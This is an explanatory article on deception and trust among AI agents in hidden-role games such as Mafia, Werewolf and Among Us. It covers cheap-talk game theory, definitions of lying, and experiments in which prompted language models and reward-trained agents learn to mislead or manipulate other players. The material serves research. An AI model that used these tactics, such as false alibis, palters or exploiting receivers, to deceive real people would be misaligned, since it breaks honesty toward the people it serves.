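# Deception and trust among learning agents in games of unverifiable discussion

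## Hidden-role games, unverifiable talk and the meaning of deception

In a hidden-role game, or social deduction game, some players secretly belong to a side that wins by going undetected. The best known is Mafia, which Dmitry Davidoff devised in 1986 as a psychology student at Moscow State University; Werewolf is the same game with a different theme. A small informed group (the hidden side) plays against a larger uninformed one (the majority), which defends itself mainly by talking. Computer scientists use such games to study how artificial agents deceive and trust one another, because the rules give some players a reason to mislead and the software records everything they say and do.

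In one possible game of Mafia, the moderator secretly tells two of the seven players, Ben and Dora, that they are the mafia. The others know only that they themselves are citizens. At night, while everyone else's eyes are shut, Ben and Dora point at Carl, and in the morning the moderator announces that Carl is dead. In the discussion that follows, Eli says that Ben looks nervous. Dora answers that she is a citizen and that early accusers usually have something to hide. Ben adds, truthfully, that Eli was the first to accuse anybody. Goran, an honest citizen, is persuaded and declares that Eli is mafia. Four players vote for Eli and two for Ben, so Eli leaves the game, and the moderator reveals that he was a citizen. The citizens will now lose, because three of them remain against two mafia, the next night will make it two against two, and under the usual rule the mafia win once they equal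 the citizens in number.

### What players see and hear

Braverman, Etesami and Mossel (2008) formally defined the game in *Mafia*. At the start, each player learns only their own role, except that mafia members also learn who the other members are. The discussion phase, in which players talk before they vote or move, lasts a bounded number of communication rounds. In each round, every player may address the whole table and send private messages. Players then vote openly to eliminate someone, with ties broken at random, and the eliminated player's identity becomes public. Some versions add detectives, who each learn one player's side per night.

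Experimenters vary these details, which changes the evidence players have. In *Communication Shapes Collective Inference in Self-Adapting LLM Societies* (Huang and Xiao, 2026), language models play Mafia. Each player makes one public statement of at most 80 words a day, and everyone later sees who voted for whom. The main variable is the discussion format, meaning who speaks when and who hears what. Players speak all at once, in turn, or not at all. *Even More Deception* (Fauchard, Carichon and colleagues, 2026) uses a Werewolf game in which players bid for the right to speak. The roles of eliminated players stay hidden, so a village that votes someone out is not told directly whether that player was a werewolf.

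Other games differ more widely.

| Game | What players can observe | Who hears the talk | What limits discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Among Us | Movements, tasks and bodies in their vicinity | All living players, in meetings only | A meeting needs a reported body or an emergency call, and ends after a set time or number of turns |
| Avalon | Who proposed and approved each team, and how many members sabotaged its mission, but not which ones | Everyone | The number of team proposals; five rejected teams in a row within one round win the whole game for the hidden side |
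| Secret Hitler | Which policy a government enacts, but not the cards it drew and discarded | Everyone, though the two officials may not confer while they choose | No fixed clock; a vote closes each debate |
| Diplomacy | The whole board, and all orders once players reveal them together | Any pair or group in private, or everyone | A clock before each set of orders |

Diplomacy has no hidden roles. Seven players openly command rival European powers, promise one another support, and then write their orders in secret, so they hide their intentions. Among Us is unusual in giving players physical evidence. In the three-dimensional version that Ahn, Kim and colleagues (2026) built for *Lies We Can See*, two impostors hunt six crewmates. The crewmates have no public chat while they work, and each survivor can speak up to three times in a meeting. The crewmates can also win by finishing their tasks,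 without identifying anyone.

### Cheap talk

Economists call communication cheap talk when it is free to send and receive, it binds nobody, and no one can verify it. Dora's claim to be a citizen fits. It was free to make, it did not limit how she could vote, and nobody at the table could check it. Cheap talk can still have consequences. Her claim did not change any scores directly, but it helped produce votes that did.

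A costly signal works differently from cheap talk. A manufacturer's warranty, for example, is evidence of quality because it is more expensive for the maker of a bad product, who must pay for the repairs. A verifiable proof requires no such reasoning because the listener can check it directly, as when the moderator turns over Eli's card and everyone sees Eli's role. Hidden-role games often give one player proof but no way to share it. The seer in Werewolf learns a player's true role each night but can report it only in cheap talk, and a werewolf can also claim to be the seer and invent a result. Votes are not cheap talk, because they directly affect the outcome of the game. In game theory, how much information cheap talk can carry between rational players depends on how closely their interests align.

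### Kinds of learning agent

The artificial players in this research fall into four kinds, according to where their experience is stored. One kind, a policy trained from scratch, is a neural network that starts with random settings and plays many games while an algorithm adjusts it to make rewarded choices more likely. Its messages are often symbols with no prior meaning, so any tendency to mislead comes from the reward and the rules.

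A language model playing from a prompt has already learned from an enormous amount of human writing, and its weights do not change during play. In Milkowski and Weninger's *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), each player is a copy of Llama 3.2 that receives its secret role, a description of what it can see, and a menu of actions. Such an agent can still adapt within a game. In Curvo's *The Traitors* (2025), each agent has a written memory of events, suspicions and alliances, which the software gives back to it every turn. The wording of the prompt also matters a good deal. Curvo's prompts instruct the traitors to deceive, while Ahn and colleagues compare a prompt containing only rules and a role with one that adds worked examples of deceptive tactics.

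Developers can also train a language model further on games, adjusting its parameters to imitate good play or to win more often. This makes it harder to tell what the model learned from human text from what it learned through the reward. The last kind of agent keeps its parameters fixed and carries written notes between games. After each game, Huang and Xiao's players see the result and everyone's true role, then rewrite their strategy notes. They carry only these notes into the next game, where they play a new role.

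### Lies and other ways to mislead

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) gives the traditional definition of a lie as a statement that the speaker believes to be false, made to another person with the intention that this person believe it. Goran's declaration that Eli was mafia was false, but it was not a lie because he believed it. A true statement can also be a lie. In a story by Jean-Paul Sartre, a prisoner lies to his interrogators about where his comrade is hiding by sending them to a cemetery, and the comrade turns out to be there.

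Ben's remark that Eli had accused first was also true, and Ben made it to turn the other players against an innocent man. Philosophers call this a palter. Neither a palter nor silence is a lie on the traditional definition, but both can deceive. To deceive people, in the traditional sense, is to intentionally cause them to hold a belief that one knows or believes to be false. "Deceive" is therefore a success verb, meaning that a lie nobody believes is still a lie but has deceived no one. Deception also does not require words. Ahn and colleagues observed impostors that pretended to carry out tasks and reported the bodies of players they had just killed.

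Many game studies divide deception more finely, using the interpersonal deception theory that the communication researchers David Buller and Judee Burgoon published in 1996. Falsification is saying what one knows to be false, concealment is withholding relevant facts, and equivocation is misleading through vagueness. Milkowski and Weninger illustrate each type with an example from Among Us. An impostor falsifies by claiming, after a killing in the electrical room, to have spent the whole time in the medical bay. An impostor conceals by reporting that they finished some tasks quickly and leaving out the death that occurred nearby. Their example of equivocation is "I was near Storage earlier, but I didn't really see what happened." An honest crewmate with a poor view might say the same thing, so equivocation is hard to identify from the words alone.

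Mafia players can be deceived even though they all expect lies. Some philosophers hold that lying requires a setting in which speakers vouch for the truth of what they say, which might suggest that nobody can lie in such a game. Jennifer Saul, who defends a view of this kind, doubts that people in a totalitarian state are lying when they recite official praise that both speakers and hearers know to be false. In Mafia, however, the majority knows that somebody is probably lying without knowing who. A false claim can therefore still give them false beliefs, though their consent to the game may excuse the liar.

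### Intent and effect

These definitions all require an intention, and it is unclear what would count as one in a machine. The definition that Fauchard and colleagues adopt for Werewolf also requires one, because it describes deception as deliberately manipulating others' beliefs by communicating what one believes to be false. That wording also excludes Ben's true remark. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) defines deceit as output that misrepresents what the system knows, with the intent both to mislead and to achieve some objective.

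Shkolnikov uses a thought experiment to show that output alone cannot establish whether a machine is deceiving anyone. A machine tosses one coin to decide whether to trade on inside information and another to decide whether to admit it. A quarter of the time it will trade and deny it, which looks like deceit, but the machine did not select the denial for its effect on anyone. A language model's false answers can be misread in a similar way. Models usually pick each word at random, weighted by probability, so a model may give a false answer even when it favoured the true one. It may also favour a falsehood for reasons unrelated to the listener, such as having learned a common misconception. Even a model that favours a falsehood because the falsehood misleads may be pursuing a goal that someone else supplied, like a person reading out a misleading script.

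This last point applies to most hidden-role experiments with prompted models, since the prompt specifies which side the agent is on and what that side needs. Such an experiment can show that a model misleads others when it plays a werewolf, but not whether it would deceive without being assigned that role.

Functional definitions of deception do not require intention. Chen, Fang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *AI Deception*, adapt theirs from the study of animal signals. A signal is deceptive if the receiver forms a belief that conflicts with the sender's and acts reasonably on it, and that action benefits or could benefit the sender. Dora's claim and Ben's remark both qualify, but Goran's does not, since he believed it himself and it made his side lose the game. To separate deception from error, Chen and colleagues look for a misleading signal that becomes more likely when it benefits the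 sender, recurs in similar situations, and demonstrably changes what receivers do. The coin-tossing machine fails this test because its denials are no more common after a trade than without one.

An experimenter can test for such a pattern by changing the payoffs and watching the behaviour, which is an advantage over guessing at intentions. But the functional definition compares the receiver's belief with the sender's, so the experimenter still has to find out what the sender believed. The definition is also less useful for predicting what a misleading agent will do in new situations. Its effects are enough to measure the damage it does in one game, but predicting its behaviour elsewhere requires some account of why it misled, and Shkolnikov's distinctions matter for that.

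### Trust as belief and as behaviour

Trust, too, can mean either a belief or a behaviour. The belief is one player's confidence that another is on the same side or is telling the truth, and the behaviour is acting on that confidence by following the other player's advice, voting with them or sharing information. Curvo's agents record their beliefs as running hypotheses about one another's roles, while one of his scores measures the stability of trust from the agents' votes.

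One sense of trust often occurs without the other. Ben and Dora vote together because they know each other's roles, and neither has had to earn the other's confidence. A citizen may follow a majority she doubts to avoid standing out. Votes also change because anyone whose target has just left the game must choose another. Sharing information is no more reliable a sign of trust than voting. When Fauchard and colleagues told a seer to care only about its own survival, the share of its utterances that revealed its role fell from 36 to 20 percent. The seer had been given a new goal, so the drop need not mean that it trusted its neighbours any less.

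### Role, fact and belief

Before concluding that an agent lied, a researcher would ideally know which side the agent was on, whether its statement matched events, and what it believed at the time.

Games always provide role labels, which record the side the software assigned to each player, but a role label does not show whether a particular statement was false. Werewolves say many true things, and some of them hardly lie at all. In Huang and Xiao's first games with simultaneous statements, citizens claimed to be citizens far more often than mafia did (91 percent against 30), so most of the mafia did not tell the most obvious lie in the game. A study that counts everything the hidden side says as deceptive will therefore mislabel a great deal of honest or empty talk.

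Researchers can check only some of what players say against facts. A text version of Among Us logs each player's location and every killing, so a researcher can compare an alibi with the log. Mafia offers less to check. Claims about roles and past votes are true or false, but there is no event to check against a player's impression that another looked nervous. In Diplomacy, a researcher can compare a promise with the orders that followed and identify commitment breaking, which means acting differently from what one announced. But the researcher can't tell from this record whether the player never meant the promise or meant it and later changed her mind.

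No game records belief directly. The closest evidence is what a player says about roles, because the hidden side knows them. When Dora claims to be a citizen, she contradicts what the moderator told her. A language model gets this information in its prompt, although a weak model may lose track of it. Asking the agent afterwards what it believed is less reliable than it sounds. Shkolnikov describes a model that agrees to choose a secret number between 1 and 10 and names one several turns later. If chance enters only at the final answer, every copy of the model is in an identical state until then, yet different copies may name different numbers, so no copy can have settled on its own number beforehand. An agent may likewise invent its later account of why it accused someone.

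Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, infer belief from many answers instead of one. They gave models transcripts of Werewolf games as a non-werewolf player would have seen them, and put 16 differently worded questions about whether a certain other player was the werewolf. Some asked for a probability and others for a decision, such as how to vote if this were the last round. For each of 500 cases they then estimated a single number *z* between 0 and 1, the model's degree of belief, and assumed that it governs every yes-or-no decision through

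logit Pr(yes) = *a* + *b* · logit(*z*),

where the logit of a probability *p* is log(*p*/(1 − *p*)), and *a* and *b* depend on the question. If the model has no stable belief, no single number will fit all its answers. For the most capable models one number did well. Across Werewolf, a medical task and a forecasting task, it predicted answers that the researchers had held back, with ranking scores of roughly 0.8 to 0.95, where 0.5 is chance. Weaker models were much less predictable.

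This is good evidence that "belief" is a useful word for what strong models do, and it gives the definitions above something to refer to. It does not show that lies can be detected, because the models were reading a transcript from the majority's side rather than speaking as werewolves. Smolin and Wilder also found that a model's belief shifts as it reasons, so a measurement taken before or after a statement may miss the belief behind it.

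## What game theory predicts when talk is free and cannot be checked

Game-theoretic models specify what players believe, so theorists do not have to measure it. Each player knows certain facts, understands the rules and everyone's incentives, and revises beliefs correctly as the game goes on. The theorist then looks for an equilibrium, which is a set of strategies in which no player would gain by changing only their own. For cheap talk, the main question is how much information messages can carry in equilibrium.

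### Babbling and informative equilibria

Sometimes messages carry no information. *Signaling Games* (2007) defines a babbling equilibrium as one in which the sender's message does not depend on what the sender knows, and the receiver's action does not depend on the message. Neither side has a reason to change, because the receiver would learn nothing by listening and the sender cannot influence a receiver who ignores the message.

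Every cheap-talk game has a babbling equilibrium, but some also have informative ones. If two friends want to meet and one says which café she is going to, she has no reason to lie and her friend has no reason to doubt her. *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) rejects two assumptions that economists have sometimes made, that cheap talk generally works and that it is never credible.

Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, analysed cases in which the two sides' interests partly conflict. In the standard example, an adviser knows a number *t*, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and a decision-maker who does not know *t* chooses an action *a*. The decision-maker wants *a* to equal *t*, the adviser wants it to equal *t* + *b*, and each one's loss is the square of the distance between *a* and their ideal action. The adviser might be a department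 head who always wants a slightly larger budget than the firm would choose.

Suppose that the bias *b* is 1/20. Exact reports cannot be credible, because an adviser whom the decision-maker believed would add 1/20 to every one of them. Vaguer reports can be. Let the adviser say only which of several intervals contains *t*, so that the decision-maker's best response is the midpoint of that interval. An adviser whose number falls exactly on the border between two intervals must then be indifferent between their midpoints, since otherwise advisers with numbers close to the border would misreport. For a border *t*ᵢ, this means that

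*t*ᵢ + *b* = ½ · [(*t*ᵢ₋₁ + *t*ᵢ)/2 + (*t*ᵢ + *t*ᵢ₊₁)/2],

which simplifies to

(*t*ᵢ₊₁ − *t*ᵢ) = (*t*ᵢ − *t*ᵢ₋₁) + 4*b*.

Each interval is therefore 4*b*, or 1/5, longer than the one below it. Three intervals have lengths *x*, *x* + 1/5 and *x* + 2/5, which add up to 1, so *x* is 2/15 and the cut points are 2/15 and 7/15. Four intervals are impossible because the extra lengths alone would total 6/5. The decision-maker answers the three messages with 1/15, 3/10 and 11/15, and the average squared error is about 0.016, compared with 0.083 under babbling.

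A larger bias allows fewer intervals. An equilibrium with *N* intervals requires 2*N*(*N* − 1)*b* < 1, so only babbling is possible once *b* reaches 1/4. Crawford and Sobel showed more broadly, under some further assumptions, that the receiver does better when the two sides' preferences are more similar, provided that both sides coordinate on the most informative equilibrium. With a bias of 1/20, however, babbling and a two-interval equilibrium are also possible, and the definition of equilibrium does not determine which one players will reach.

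### Why "I am a citizen" stops being informative

In Mafia, the conflict over role claims is much greater than a small bias. Suppose that two of seven players are mafia, that all five citizens say "I am a citizen", and that each mafioso says it half the time. Anyone who stays silent must be mafia. A player who makes the claim is mafia with probability 1/6, down from 2/7 for a player chosen at random. Voters who work this out will spare the claimants, so no mafioso should stay silent. Once both mafiosi always make the claim, the probability returns to 2/7, so the claim is worthless as evidence.

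The same reasoning applies to other starting points. The mafia gain by copying a claim that citizens make more often and that protects them, and by dropping one that voters notice the mafia make more often. An MIT OpenCourseWare lecture on cheap talk gives the general rule that every equilibrium is uninformative if the sender always wants the receiver to take the same action. Here, citizens and mafia alike want the others to vote for somebody else. Players who have not yet worked out these incentives can behave differently, as most of the mafia did in Huang and Xiao's first games.

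Talk can still help citizens coordinate, because they share an interest in voting together. Farrell (1987) showed that cheap talk could partly coordinate firms deciding which should enter a market with room for only one, but not completely if there was even a small conflict between them.

Talk can again convey information about roles if lying is costly or if others can check the claim. Most economic models assume either that lying is free or, as *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* explains, that senders can withhold information but cannot lie. Kartik (2003), in *Information Transmission with Cheap and Almost-Cheap Talk*, combines free messages with others that are costly to falsify. In Mafia, the group can check a claim by voting the claimant out and seeing their role, but this hurts the group if the claim was true. Repeated play can also make lying costly if a player caught lying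 loses credibility later.

Players can also make copying harder by committing to their messages before they hear anyone else's. The hidden side cannot safely copy a claim if it does not know which claim is right. *Hidden-Role Games* (Carminati, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which two loyal players and one adversary vote to elect one of themselves, and the loyal side wins if a loyal player is elected. If the two loyal role cards are identical, the adversary can pose as loyal, so the loyal side wins at most 2/3 of the time. The loyal side can always win if the loyal cards carry different labels, because each loyal player announces their label and the adversary can only duplicate one of them or say something obviously false. The loyal players then elect whoever made a valid announcement that nobody else made.

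Ordinary Avalon cards also differ in this way, but players conventionally ignore the differences. The example shows that the copying argument depends on citizens having no private facts in common that the hidden side lacks.

### The zero-information game

If nothing that players say or do reveals their roles, a vote is no better than a random draw. In the zero-information game, every vote removes a random player and the mafia kill a citizen every night. With four players and one mafioso, the first vote removes the mafioso with probability 1/4. Otherwise a citizen leaves, the mafioso kills another overnight, and the last citizen faces the mafioso alone. Each votes for the other, and a random draw settles the tie. The citizens' chance of winning is therefore

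1/4 + 3/4 · 1/2 = 5/8.

This calculation assumes that the mafia must outnumber the citizens to win. If equal numbers are enough, the game ends after the first night and the citizens win only 1/4 of the time. The two rules give the same results when the number of players is odd.

Migdał (2010), in *A mathematical model of the Mafia game*, solved the game for any number of players *n* and mafia *m*. A vote removes a citizen with probability (*n* − *m*)/*n* and a mafioso with probability *m*/*n*, and then another citizen dies at night. The mafia's chance of winning, *w*, therefore satisfies

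*w*(*n*, *m*) = [(*n* − *m*)/*n*] · *w*(*n* − 2, *m*) + [*m*/*n*] · *w*(*n* − 2, *m* − 1).

It is 0 when no mafia remain and 1 when they outnumber the citizens. Migdał's exact solution is

*w*(*n*, *m*) = 1 − Σ (−1)ⁱ · C(*m*, *i*) · (*n* − *i*)!! / [*n*!! · (*r* − *i*)!!], summed from *i* = 0 to *m*.

Here C(*m*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* of the *m* mafia, and *r* is 0 for even *n* and 1 for odd *n*. The double factorial *n*!! is the product *n*(*n* − 2)(*n* − 4) and so on, down to 2 or 1. It extends to negative odd numbers through the rule *k*!! = *k* · (*k* − 2)!!, and any term that divides by the double factorial of a negative even number counts as zero. With one mafioso, the solution reduces to (*n* − 1)!!/*n*!!. For four players this is 3/8, which is consistent with the citizens' 5/8. With seven players and two mafia, as in the game that opens the previous section, the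 mafia would win 77 percent of the time.

Adding a citizen can help the mafia. A lone mafioso wins 27 percent of games with eight players but 41 percent with nine. Each day and night together remove two players, so the ninth player gives the citizens no extra vote and makes each vote less likely to eliminate the mafioso.

### How the majority can guarantee a random vote

Braverman and colleagues proved that, without detectives, the citizens can do no better than eliminating players at random. Their argument extends the one about role claims to everything a citizen might say or do. The mafia can follow any plan the citizens adopt, pretending to be citizens until they have a majority. Until then, nothing distinguishes the two groups, so each vote eliminates a random player.

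Because the mafia cannot be trusted to vote at random, Braverman and colleagues have each of the *R* surviving players choose a whole number from 0 to *R* − 1, and all the players announce their numbers simultaneously. They divide the sum by *R* and add 1 to the remainder to get the position of the player to eliminate. One honest random number makes the outcome random, whatever the mafia choose. The citizens then vote for the selected player, and the mafia cannot outvote them while the citizens are in the majority.

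Speaking in turn would ruin the method. Suppose there are five players, the first four numbers add up to 11, and the last speaker is a mafioso who wants to eliminate player 3. The mafioso says 1, which brings the total to 12. Dividing 12 by 5 leaves a remainder of 2, which selects player 3.

The guarantee also fails when the two sides are equal in number. *Optimal Strategy in Werewolf Game* (Wang, 2024) showed that two werewolves facing two villagers should obey the draw if it selects a villager. If it selects a werewolf, they should both vote for a villager to force a tie. This reveals who they are, but it raises their chance of winning from 3/4 to 7/8.

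In *The Traitors*, a television version of Mafia, discussion is open and sequential, so the last speaker could steer a draw of this kind. If the faithful, who are the majority, vote at random instead, the traitors can concentrate their votes on one victim, and nobody can tell a planned vote from a random one. Knight (2026), in *Vote-Left*, proposes that players agree on a circular order, such as the alphabetical order of their names, and that each player vote for the next survivor in that order. Every player then receives exactly one vote, and a random tie-break chooses the victim. If anyone votes differently, the others can see it and vote that player out the next day.

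This threat stops working near the end of the game. With seven players and two traitors, the traitors can break the rule to banish one of the faithful and then murder another, but three faithful remain and can punish them. With six players, the same moves leave two faithful and two traitors, which is enough for the traitors to win. Knight therefore has the faithful switch to random voting once no more than 2*m* + 2 players remain, where *m* is the number of surviving traitors. The table gives the exact chances for games that start with 22 players.

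| How the faithful vote | How the traitors vote | Faithful win with 3 traitors | Faithful win with 4 traitors |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | At random | 24.8% | 13.6% |
| At random | Together, against one of the faithful | 5.5% | 0.1% |
| Vote-Left throughout | Vote-Left, then together near the end | 13.6% | 5.9% |
| Vote-Left, then at random | Vote-Left, then together near the end | 22.4% | 11.1% |

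Knight proves that the switching strategy is an equilibrium of the whole game when there is one traitor. With more traitors, no player gains by being the first to break the rule before the switch, but how the faithful should play the last rounds is an open question. The proofs assume that players want to survive personally, since only survivors share the prize. A traitor who cared only about the team would sometimes accept punishment, although the largest gain Knight found from doing so was 1.9 percentage points. A more practical weakness is that faithful players who ignored the rule would provide cover for traitors who broke it.

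The traitors won 54 (61 percent) of the 89 completed seasons that one side won outright. Random voting would give them between 62.5 and 86.4 percent, depending on the starting numbers. The faithful may have learned something from discussion, but the show also lets traitors recruit new members and has a different ending, so the comparison is rough.

### How many mafia make a fair game, and what a detective changes

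Braverman and colleagues found that a game without detectives is balanced only if the mafia's size is roughly the square root of the number of players. If the mafia has about *η*√*R* members among *R* players, with *η* fixed, its chance of winning in large games stays between two limits that are strictly above 0 and below 1. That chance approaches 1 as *η* becomes large and 0 as *η* becomes small.

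The square root appears because the mafia lose members only by day. Each full round removes two players, and the one removed by day is a mafioso with probability *m*/*n*, so the mafia shrink at half the proportional rate of the whole group. When the group is down to a quarter of its original size, the mafia are on average down to half of theirs. If 100 mafia start among 10,000 players, about ten are left when 100 players remain, and about two when four remain. A much larger mafia would have reached a majority by then, and a much smaller one would probably have died out. For even numbers of players, Huang and Xiao calculate that the fair number of mafia approaches 0.6745√*n*. Seven mafia among 100 players win 53 percent of zero-information games.

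Braverman and colleagues conjectured that if *d* of every *r* rounds are votes, the fair size grows as *R* to the power *d*/*r*. *A Theoretical Study of Mafia Games* (2008) gives an argument for this conjecture, and Huang and Xiao describe that argument as conditional.

If there is even one detective, the mafia must be a fixed fraction of the population to have a comparable chance of winning. The detective gains most from identifying citizens, because citizens who can trust one another can coordinate secretly, as the mafia do. In one strategy, when 1 percent of the players are mafia, the detective investigates for a number of nights equal to a tenth of the original population, and has at least about an 80 percent chance of surviving that long. The detective then privately sends the list of known citizens to everyone on it and asks the whole group to vote the detective out. The elimination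 reveals the detective's role, which confirms the list. The listed citizens then use anonymous votes to agree on whom to eliminate next.

A mafioso could falsely claim to be the detective, so the citizens eliminate everyone who makes the claim, in the order they spoke. The claim therefore carries a penalty, and the roles revealed at elimination show whether it was true. Wang objects that many real games do not reveal the roles of eliminated players or allow private conversations, and the strategy needs both. Braverman and colleagues also give a version without private messages, in which the detective waits until most of the survivors are known citizens and then publishes the list. This version is much weaker, because for a mafia of less than 1/72 of the players, their proof guarantees only that the detective gets that far with probability above 1/108.

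### Computing equilibria of hidden-role games

The strategies above are for particular games, but Carminati and colleagues define an equilibrium for hidden-role games in general. The majority choose the joint strategy with the best guaranteed result, assuming that the hidden side knows this strategy and responds as well as it can. Nash equilibrium is unsuitable because it considers changes by only one player at a time, which can leave a whole team with a poor joint plan. The majority must also commit first. If the hidden side did, the majority could agree on a long password that the hidden side did not know and expose anyone who failed to say it.

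Carminati and colleagues calculate such an equilibrium by imagining a trustworthy mediator. Loyal players privately report what they know, and the mediator tells every player what to do. Members of the hidden side can lie to the mediator, but only with reports that a loyal player could have sent, since any other report would expose them. This reduces the problem to a two-party contest between the mediator and the hidden side, which computers can solve efficiently. Real groups have no mediator, but cryptographic protocols can replace it if most players are loyal and can send private messages.

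The calculation takes polynomial time (time that grows only as a power of the game's size) if the number of players is fixed, players can send private messages, and the hidden side is a minority that acts as one. Without private messages the problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case in polynomial time. Private messages also improve the loyal side's chances. Suppose that five players, one of them a saboteur, each choose 0 or 1 at the same moment, and the loyal side wins only if all five choices match. The loyal side wins 1/16 of the time with public talk and 1/6 of the time with private messages.

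Carminati and colleagues also solved several versions of Avalon exactly. With five players and no special roles, the majority can guarantee winning 30 percent of games. Adding Merlin, a loyal player who knows the hidden side, raises this to 67 percent, even though the hidden side can still win at the end by guessing who Merlin is. If one member of the hidden side is invisible to Merlin, the figure falls to 41 percent.

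When both members of the hidden side are invisible to Merlin, Merlin knows nothing, yet the majority still wins 28 percent of the time. One might expect only 20 percent, which is 30 percent multiplied by the 2/3 chance that the hidden side guesses Merlin wrongly. Being Merlin is a private fact that sets one loyal player apart, like the different labels in the card example.

These percentages are guarantees for perfect players who can communicate privately, whereas at a real table everyone hears everything. Many of the exact values are awkward fractions such as 731/1782, which Carminati and colleagues take as a sign that most of the optimal strategies would make little sense to people. They also expect optimal messages to look more like cryptography than conversation. For games with only public talk, no one yet knows whether any finite calculation can find the equilibrium in general.

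### Where real discussion departs from the models

The copying argument holds only if the mafia imitate citizens perfectly, which real players often cannot do. Migdał observed that when strangers play, the victim is usually a random person, such as someone who is always nervous, while people who know one another well can recognise very faint signals. Citizens who notice such signals can do better than the zero-information game predicts. However, they are guaranteed that baseline only if they insist on a random draw. If they debate instead, they can do worse, because a persuasive mafioso may talk them into eliminating one of their own.

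The protective strategies also depend on common knowledge. Everyone must know the rule, know that the others know it, and expect them to follow it. Wang's version treats anyone who disobeys the draw as a werewolf, so a citizen who adds the numbers incorrectly could be eliminated. Knight's switch to random voting requires the faithful to know how many traitors are left, which recruitment would conceal.

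Citizens can safely plan in public because these strategies work even if the hidden side knows them. But someone has to propose the plan, and enough others have to accept it without knowing which side the proposer is on. The models assume this has already happened, and they don't describe how players would find an equilibrium through experience. A mafioso has to discover that copying the citizens' claims helps the mafia win, and the citizens have to discover that those claims are no longer informative. Agents that learn only from wins and losses may discover this slowly or not at all.

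## Agents trained by reward to speak, listen and mislead

Training by reward is called reinforcement learning. The older experiments use agents trained from scratch, which have to invent meanings for their messages and learn whether to trust the messages they receive.

### Why learned messages lose their meaning

Two such agents can develop a code if they share a reward. If the sender happens to use one symbol more often in a certain situation, and the receiver happens to respond well, both earn more and training strengthens both habits.

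Opposed interests have the reverse effect, much as they make "I am a citizen" worthless in Mafia. If werewolves happen to send symbol 3 more often than villagers do, villagers learn to vote against its senders, and werewolves then learn to send it less. Once the symbol is no longer evidence of anything and villagers stop reacting to it, no symbol earns more reward than any other, so training no longer favors any of them. The players are then in a babbling equilibrium, which they reached through training rather than by calculating it.

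Noukhovitch and colleagues (2021), in *Emergent Communication under Competition*, found that this loss is gradual. They used a sender-receiver game in which the conflict is set as an angle, from 0 degrees, where both agents want the same action, to 180 degrees, where their interests are opposed. Earlier experiments with competing agents had reported only failures to communicate, but here standard learning algorithms produced communication under partial conflict. The messages carried less information as interests diverged, and almost none from about 120 degrees. This broadly matches Crawford and Sobel's model, in which messages also become useless before the conflict is total.

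Noukhovitch and colleagues also distinguish communication from manipulation, in which the sender profits at the receiver's expense. Manipulation is hard to sustain while the receiver is still learning, because it can learn to ignore the sender. *The Emergence of Adversarial Communication in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes a design that removes this defence. A team first learns to cooperate by exchanging messages. The experimenters then freeze the team's parameters, replace one member with an agent that pursues only its own reward, and train that agent alone. If the rewards come from a limited pool, the experimenters expect the new agent to lie about its state and observations to get a larger share.

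### Messages that nobody uses

A communication channel can look informative even when it has no effect. Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019), in *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*, separate two conditions for communication. Positive signalling means that an agent's messages are statistically related to what it observes or does. Positive listening means that the messages change the receiving agent's behaviour.

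Lowe and colleagues trained pairs of agents on small games with partly conflicting interests. Both agents saw the payoffs, which changed every round, then exchanged symbols and acted simultaneously. To measure signalling, the researchers calculated the mutual information between an agent's message *m* and its own next action *a*,

Σ *p*(*a*, *m*) · log [*p*(*a*, *m*) / (*p*(*a*) · *p*(*m*))],

which is 0 if the two are unrelated. With two equally likely actions, a perfect announcement would score 0.69. The agents scored 0.20, so they appeared to be announcing their moves at least some of the time.

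However, the score was also 0.20 when the software replaced every message with a random one before delivering it. The random messages could not have helped anyone, so usefulness cannot explain the correlation. It arose because the same internal layers of the network produced both the action and the message. When Lowe and colleagues used separate networks for the two, the score fell to 0.03.

They therefore recommend testing the receiver by changing the message, holding everything else fixed, and checking whether the receiver's action probabilities change. In 89 percent of the games with two actions, changing the message made almost no difference. This test also matters for deception, because researchers who study only the sender cannot tell whether its lies work.

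### Learning to coordinate and vote without words

In *RLupus*, Brandizzi, Grossi and Iocchi (2021) let Werewolf players communicate in invented symbols. A player could send a signal with every vote, and the experimenters fixed the signal's length and number of possible values in advance. Only the villagers learned, while the werewolves followed one of three scripts: they voted for random villagers, all voted for the same villager, or took revenge on villagers who had voted for a werewolf.

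With nine players and werewolves that voted at random, the villagers won 4.4 percent of games without a signal, 19 percent with one binary symbol and 45 percent with nine. More capacity did not always help. The villagers' win rate fell back to 19 percent when each of the nine symbols could take nine values. With 21 players, one binary symbol lowered it from 42 to 25 percent, although nine binary symbols raised it to 98 percent. Brandizzi and colleagues suspect that the one-symbol training run got stuck on a poor strategy.

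Such large gains are good evidence that the villagers used the channel, but how they used it is unclear. With nine players, the average share of players voting for the same target stayed at about 47 percent, so the signals did not simply create larger voting blocs. Brandizzi and colleagues left the meaning of the symbols for later work. With 16 players, learning without communication raised the villagers' win rate from 56.9 to 90.2 percent, and one binary symbol added another 8 points.

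Brandizzi and colleagues did not let the werewolves learn, because two learning sides would keep changing the problem for each other. The werewolves therefore could not discover how to imitate the villagers' signals, which worked like a password. As a result, the experiment tests coordination but provides little evidence about lying.

Kopparapu, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues (2022) let both sides learn in *Hidden Agenda*, where one impostor and four crewmates move around a two-dimensional spaceship. The crewmates win by delivering enough fuel or voting out the impostor. The impostor wins by freezing crewmates with a beam or getting them voted out until only one is still active. The players have no language, but they can see one another's votes and change their own during each 25-step voting phase. Only the final votes count, so the earlier ones are a form of cheap talk.

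Ten training runs, identical except for their random starting points, ended in three different ways. The impostor won mainly by freezing crewmates in five runs, and the crewmates won mainly by voting in three and by delivering fuel in two. Kopparapu and colleagues call these outcomes equilibria, but not in the game-theoretic sense. One side gets ahead and wins so efficiently that the other rarely has a success to learn from. A single run is therefore poor evidence of what a game's rules favour.

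During training, the agents in these runs also practised predicting every player's role, and the part of the network that estimated future rewards could see the true roles. Without this help for the crewmates, all ten runs ended with the impostor winning mainly by freezing. The crewmates' role predictions improved early in the runs they came to dominate.

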